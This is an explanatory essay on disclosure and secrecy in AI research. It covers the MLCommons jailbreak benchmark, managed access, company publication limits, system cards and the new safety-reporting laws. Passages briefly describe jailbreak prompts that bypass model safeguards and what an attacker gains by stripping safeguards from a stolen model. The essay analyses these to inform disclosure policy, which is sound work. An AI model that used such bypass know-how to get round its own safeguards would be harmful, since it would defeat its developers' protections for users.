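Under the 2026 NeurIPS code of ethics, the owner of a flawed system sets the terms of disclosure. Authors get no guidance when a system has no owner or the owner has no procedure. Authors of risky models should control their use, but they should also make available the source code, model weights and settings that outsiders need to scrutinise their work. They could probably do both by giving access to vetted researchers. Similar restrictions already apply to reviewers, who must keep submitted code and data confidential and use them only for reviewing.

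MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, has adopted more specific rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11% to 19%. The consortium published some of the material behind this result and restricted the rest to authorised auditors and researchers.

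| Material | Published | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall result, and combined results by type of hazard and attack | Each model's results by type of hazard and attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, prompts and code |
| Scoring | Stages, rules and error rates | The models that scored replies, their instructions and thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether those attackers lacked information or physical materials. Publishing information adds less danger if attackers already have it and something else is holding them back.

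Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined results for weapons that could kill indiscriminately. They do plan to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said that organisations working against it would find them valuable, but they are waiting until they can report reliable margins of error.

Restricting the prompts also improves the benchmark, because companies cannot train their models on prompts they have not seen. MLCommons therefore benefits from withholding, unlike most authors. However, few people can check the work. Maple and colleagues report that a member organisation has reviewed the attacks, but a sceptic would want a reviewer from outside the consortium. JailbreakBench, another test of model safeguards, by contrast requires open materials so that anyone can repeat a result.

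### Managed access to a study of protein screening

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used managed access for a paper in *Science* in October 2025. This means that a responsible body decides who may see sensitive material and on what terms. The researchers, some of them at Microsoft, had found that AI-designed versions of harmful proteins could get past the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to improve it.

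Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code. No agency would accept this job during the bird flu dispute. IBBIS has divided the material into tiers by risk. Applicants explain who they are and why they want the material, and experts consider their requests. The authors therefore received full credit for a paper in a leading journal without giving every reader the material most useful to an attacker.

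### Credit without full publication

A redacted paper fits existing careers best, because a hiring committee counts it like any other publication. At a conference, reviewers could read the full version in confidence before the organisers published a shorter one. NeurIPS would first have to decide whether a redacted paper can meet its requirement that papers give enough information to reproduce the results. Authors and reviewers could also misjudge which details are safe to publish. The Partnership on AI describes a scenario in which a student reconstructs a whole system from the parts its developers had considered harmless.

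Giving vetted researchers the missing details lets them check the result, build on it and cite it. Somebody has to vet the applicants, possibly for many years. If 200 people apply each year and each application takes two hours, vetting takes 400 hours a year, or ten working weeks. A student who withholds details from her paper cannot take this on, so she would need an organisation like IBBIS to do it. Whoever does the vetting may also find it easier to trust applicants from famous universities, which would add to the advantages those applicants already have.

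An author who cannot publish even a redacted paper could still protect her priority with a sealed, time-stamped record:

1. She runs the finished manuscript through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters.
2. She posts the string where everyone can see the date. In practice nobody can reconstruct the manuscript from it.
3. If a rival publishes or the danger passes, she releases the manuscript. Anyone can run the same program on it and compare the strings. If she had changed even a comma, they would not match.

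Maple and colleagues mention time-stamped submissions as a way to preserve credit without publishing attack material. A sealed record could also help with what the Partnership on AI calls evented release, in which an author delays publication until some event, such as another group nearing the same result. The author may not learn of a rival until the rival's preprint appears, but the record would still prove that she had the result first.

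The record does not prove that the result is correct. An author could also seal ten guesses and later open only the correct one. To prevent this, trusted reviewers could read the manuscript beforehand and confirm that it is sound. Conferences would also have to recognise the record. Under the NeurIPS rules for 2026, a rival's preprint from February could count against the originality of an author's paper even if she had sealed the same result a year earlier. The organisers could solve this by treating the record's date as the paper's date.

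Some results may remain dangerous indefinitely, so their authors could never open the record and would need credit for work that almost nobody will read. The Partnership on AI suggests certifying researchers who act on the advice of an expert panel. The panel could state that a result was correct, deserved publication and was too dangerous to release. Committees that count accepted papers would probably ignore such a certificate unless a leading conference gave it the same standing as a paper.

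### Who would decide

An author is a poor judge of how dangerous her own result is. When only publication brings credit, she has reason to underestimate the danger. If a certificate for a withheld result counted as much as a paper, she would have reason to exaggerate it, especially if her result was too weak to survive open scrutiny. The panel would therefore have to judge the quality of the science as strictly as a conference does.

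The Partnership on AI proposes a pool of security specialists, social scientists, ethicists and representatives of affected communities, all bound by strict confidentiality agreements. The specialists who best understand a new method may work for a competitor, and they would remember what they had read despite the agreement. A national panel would also have limited reach. The Partnership notes that the US biosecurity board would need equivalents in other countries, and that nobody knows whether the journals would have followed the board's original advice on the bird flu papers.

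Giving more people a veto can make decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something useful. Suppose an employer, a funder, a conference and two outside experts each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper. If any one of them can block it, the paper has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of staying unpublished. If blocking it takes at least three objections, the chance is below 1%.

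A committee that decides by majority vote will occasionally approve a paper despite a danger that one member has spotted. This is probably acceptable for most papers, but giving each member a veto may be worth its drawbacks when a mistake could kill large numbers of people.

Conferences already have confidential reviewers and can give authors the credit they need, so they could run such a panel more easily than most other bodies. But they usually see a paper only at submission, when a preprint may already be online. The panel would have to accept requests before submission and answer them within a week or two. Otherwise, a student who asked for advice could miss a deadline.

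## What AI companies allow to be published

A researcher at a company usually needs her employer's permission before she submits a paper, so conferences never see the papers that employers block. Conference reviewers judge whether a result is sound and new, while a manager may consider whether publishing it would help a competitor or make a product look bad. An author can submit a rejected paper to another conference, but if her employer refuses permission, she cannot publish it anywhere, including in journals and on preprint servers.

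### Approval at Google DeepMind

Technology companies used to recruit academics partly by promising they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret, and in some cases to stop publishing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to the summary of the report in Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied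 to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, according to the scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists among them papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of language models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. The company also held back a study of security weaknesses in an OpenAI model because it might have looked hostile.

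DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. ZDNet Korea (2025) reported that DeepMind pointed to the hundreds of papers it still published and told the Financial Times that it releases security papers after giving the affected company a chance to act. Several of the newspaper's sources had left DeepMind, so they may have been more dissatisfied than most of its staff. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, and it could publish hundreds of papers a year while strictly controlling the few that matter most to competitors.

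A six-month embargo can delay a conference submission by more than six months. Suppose a researcher finishes a paper on 1 April and could have submitted it to NeurIPS on 6 May. If the embargo runs from the day she finishes, it ends on 1 October, six days after ICLR's deadline. Her next chance among the three main conferences is ICML in late January, almost nine months after the NeurIPS deadline. If the embargo also covers preprints, she could lose credit for being first as well.

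Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's decision ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now be as willing to release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes. Her company builds AI tools for scientists and benefits when other people's research is free, but her worry is reasonable.

DeepMind does not appear to have announced any relaxation of its publication rules since. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the laboratory has organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini.

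### How often start-ups publish

Many highly valued AI companies publish no research. In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, which no journal had yet reviewed. They identified 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025, and searched for papers and preprints with an employee as first or last author. In most sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last author led it.

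The search found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints, according to Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives further results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that had led no publication | 166 of 317 (52.4%) |
| Companies with a paper cited more than 200 times | 24 (7.6%) |
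| Share of the group's papers from the 16 most prolific companies | 59.9% |
| Share of the group's citations to those 16 companies | 92% |
| Share of the world's 919,486 AI papers in 2025 that a unicorn led | 0.1% (950 papers) |
| Correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers | 0.017 |

The 16 most prolific companies published about 78 papers each, while the other 135 that published anything averaged about six. OpenAI received 39.4% of the group's citations, and the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii received 26.6%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

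In 2015, Ioannidis criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for publishing almost no research to support its claims, which later turned out to be fraudulent. The comparison only partly fits AI companies, because customers can test whether a chatbot writes good code, whereas patients could not check their own blood tests. But customers still depend on the company to tell them what a model was trained on and how it behaved in safety tests.

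The study may leave out much of what AI companies release, because they often announce models in blog posts and technical reports on their own websites, often with code or data. Grasso reports that people at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, call this the "blogification" of research. A start-up that releases a new model every few months has little reason to wait for a journal. The study counted preprints, so it missed technical reports only if their authors posted them elsewhere or signed them in a way the search could not match.

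A blog post can be better evidence than a paper if it comes with a model that anyone can download and test. Grasso notes that Chinese companies publish more consistently than American ones, and some also release their models. Moonshot AI, which is in the sample, released Kimi K3. Other posts contain only a chart of scores. A fairer count would record whether each company released enough, in a paper or elsewhere, for an outsider to check its main claims.

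The sample also limits the conclusions that the 52.4% figure supports. Many unicorns sell products built on other companies' models and may do no research worth publishing. Google, Meta and Microsoft are absent because they are not start-ups. And 317 companies would contribute a small share of the world's papers even if they all published eagerly.

Grasso also reports an economic explanation from people in the industry. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit because a patent stops others from selling the drug. AI companies get much weaker protection. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and patented parts of it, yet the whole industry used it without paying. That precedent gives companies good reason to keep new advances secret. Investors do not seem to mind the secrecy, judging by the near-zero correlation between papers and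 valuation, though a few extremely valuable companies can distort such a figure.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A company can also publish a large body of work at once without peer review. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that was not publicly available, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

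Lean checks proofs better than a human reviewer could. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and judge whether the result is new or interesting. Without a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check the argument line by line. One person spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years.

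OpenAI does not need a journal to accept its proofs, because its reputation ensures that people will look at them. A doctoral student who posted 722 unreviewed proofs would probably get no readers. The release also discloses the results but not the method. Mathematicians can use a correct proof without knowing how the model found it, but AI researchers cannot reproduce the system or study its failures. They see only what OpenAI chose to release, so they cannot tell how often the model's proofs were wrong.

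### Safety or commercial advantage

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding a paper because it is dangerous, commercially valuable, or both. In its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and design, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

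A company's restrictions can be better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same owner, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 specialists about the program's risks and benefits. Researchers could use the program through a website, but not to predict how a protein would bind to a new drug candidate, which was how Isomorphic hoped to make money. Commercial interest explains this limit better than fear of misuse does. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code for academic use that November.

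DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper that found Gemini performs worse than a rival. Safety cannot explain blocking it, because the finding would not help criminals. DeepMind also reportedly blocked a study of OpenAI's weaknesses. Safety might justify delaying that study to give OpenAI time to repair them, but under coordinated disclosure the researchers would have told OpenAI and published later. Blocking the study permanently would protect relations between the companies more than it would protect users.

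A company that says it is withholding research for safety reasons could make that claim more believable in several ways. It could publish its criteria before it has a particular result to hide. It could release the paper without the dangerous details, or give the full version to a government institute and to vetted researchers, including some who work for competitors. It could also state what would end the delay. If embargoed papers usually appear soon after a product launch, the embargo is probably commercial, whereas a delay that ends once other companies have fixed a flaw is consistent with a safety motive.

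An independent auditor could check a company's claim that it withholds papers for safety reasons. If she drew 20 of the withheld papers at random and found a serious hazard in all 20, she could be 95% confident that at least 86% of the withheld papers contained one. The audit would show the public whether the company used safety as an excuse, without revealing its secrets. No leading AI company appears to have agreed to such an audit.

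Commercial secrecy can be legitimate, since a company that pays for research has a fair interest in using it first. It becomes a problem when the company claims credit for being cautious, or when it conceals a danger that other developers and the public need to know about.

### Careers and freedom to move

ITdaily reported that one of the Financial Times's anonymous sources called a ban on publishing a "career killer" for a researcher. Whether it is depends on where the researcher wants to work next. Colleagues at the same company know what she did, and a rival company may learn enough from an interview and her reputation, but a university committee needs written work it can read. Three years of confidential work leave a three-year gap in her publication list, and her contract may stop her from explaining it.

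Publications also help researchers get jobs at these companies. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites research showing that young, highly cited academics are especially likely to move to industry. A researcher's papers can therefore help her get a job that prevents her from writing more of them. Returning to a university becomes harder each year, particularly for people who left before getting tenure.

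Employers may have to pay researchers more if they restrict publishing. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist had received and found that employers who allowed more open science tended to offer lower pay. AI companies can now offer pay packages large enough that many researchers accept limits on publishing.

DeepMind's recent losses are weak evidence of how much researchers value publishing. Nolan obtained figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 technical staff at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. DeepMind's share of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from nearly half in 2022–23 to less than a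 fifth in 2025–26.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that hiring worsened as DeepMind tightened its publication rules, and ITdaily reports that some researchers left because of the rules. But Nolan's sources also cited large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* also cites frustration over access to Google's own chips. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't let researchers publish everything either, so other motives probably mattered more to many of those who left.

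Contracts can restrict what researchers say as well as what they publish. In October 2026 two people who had resigned from DeepMind over Google's military work drew attention to a clause that barred them from ever criticising the company. Staff in London then found the same clause in their own contracts, and some asked Google to remove it so they could warn the public about AI's risks, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts but did not change existing ones.

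British law voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes an employee who thought the clause existed to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. A researcher who disagrees with the company about whether a result is dangerous cannot be sure that a court would side with her, and publishing the result would put both her current job and her next one at risk.

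### System cards and the Seoul commitments

Companies that withhold research papers still publish some safety information in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, how it was tested and its safeguards. The company chooses the tests, writes the card and decides when to release it. No programme committee can reject the card, so pressure to write a good one has to come from customers, journalists, governments or the company's own staff.

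In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which they would consider severe risks intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised to be open about how they implemented the framework, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself when this exception applies. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model and no penalty for breaking a promise.

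The lack of a deadline soon caused a dispute. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It described the release as experimental and said the documentation would follow. A short card appeared about three weeks later, and a Fortune headline on 17 April quoted an AI governance expert calling it "meager" and "worrisome". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google maintained that it was keeping them.

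A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, but Google published the card after they had started. Calling the release experimental did not make it less risky for them. Google could argue that the commitments did not require a card on the day of release, but the delay let it get publicity for the launch in March without facing questions about safety until April.

Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the results as evidence that the industry was withholding key information.

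The 18-point fall probably exaggerates the change. The compilers revised the questions, asking more about data and how people use the models. They also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages do not cover the same group. The scores measure disclosure, not safety, so a company could get full marks for accurately describing a dangerous model.

The best-known American developers finished in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Its compilers suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. An academic who reports her methods unusually well may get citations for it, while a company that does the same gives competitors information and journalists material for critical stories.

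### Tests with and without safeguards

System cards often leave out a comparison of the model's safety with and without safeguards, which would make their results much easier to interpret. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed leading companies' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, and that many results were too vague to guide policy.

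Suppose two companies each report that their model gives dangerous help in 2% of tests. Without safeguards, the first model does so in 5% of tests and the second in 60%. The two look equally safe as long as the safeguards work. If a new attack disables them half the time, the first model's rate rises to 3.5% and the second's to 31%. Anyone who steals the second model and removes its safeguards gets a far more dangerous tool, and readers could not tell that from the 2% figure.

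A result from the unprotected model alone can mislead in the other direction, by making an ordinary user's access look more dangerous than it is. Companies also have reasons not to publish it, since it shows attackers what they would gain by getting past the safeguards and makes an alarming headline. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give both results to approved government bodies and publish a less detailed version. This would let officials compare models, but academics would still have to rely on the public version.

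### Legal duties to publish

Laws in the European Union and California now require some safety reporting, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws differ in how much of the reporting is made public.

| Place | In force | What the public sees | What only officials receive | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
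| California | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of risks from models used internally | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but not to publish the test results. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. EU officials may therefore learn much that other researchers never see.

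California's law covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a basic report on each such model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The deadline largely fixes the problem of late reports, but the law does not count giving outsiders access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company might therefore still try to defend a late report by calling its release experimental.

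Under California law, a company may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the stated reason with the missing text. California also protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, which reduces the personal risk of challenging an employer's decision.

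It is too early to tell how much these laws have changed reporting. The leading companies already published system cards for most major models, so a card published in 2026 is not evidence that the law produced it. The 2025 Transparency Index came out weeks before California's requirements took effect, so its next edition could allow a before-and-after comparison if the compilers keep enough of the same questions. It would also help to compare developers above and below California's thresholds, because an improvement in both groups would suggest another cause.

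The laws have already given outsiders specific requirements to hold companies to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general can take such a dispute to court, whereas under the Seoul commitments the only consequence for a company would be embarrassment.
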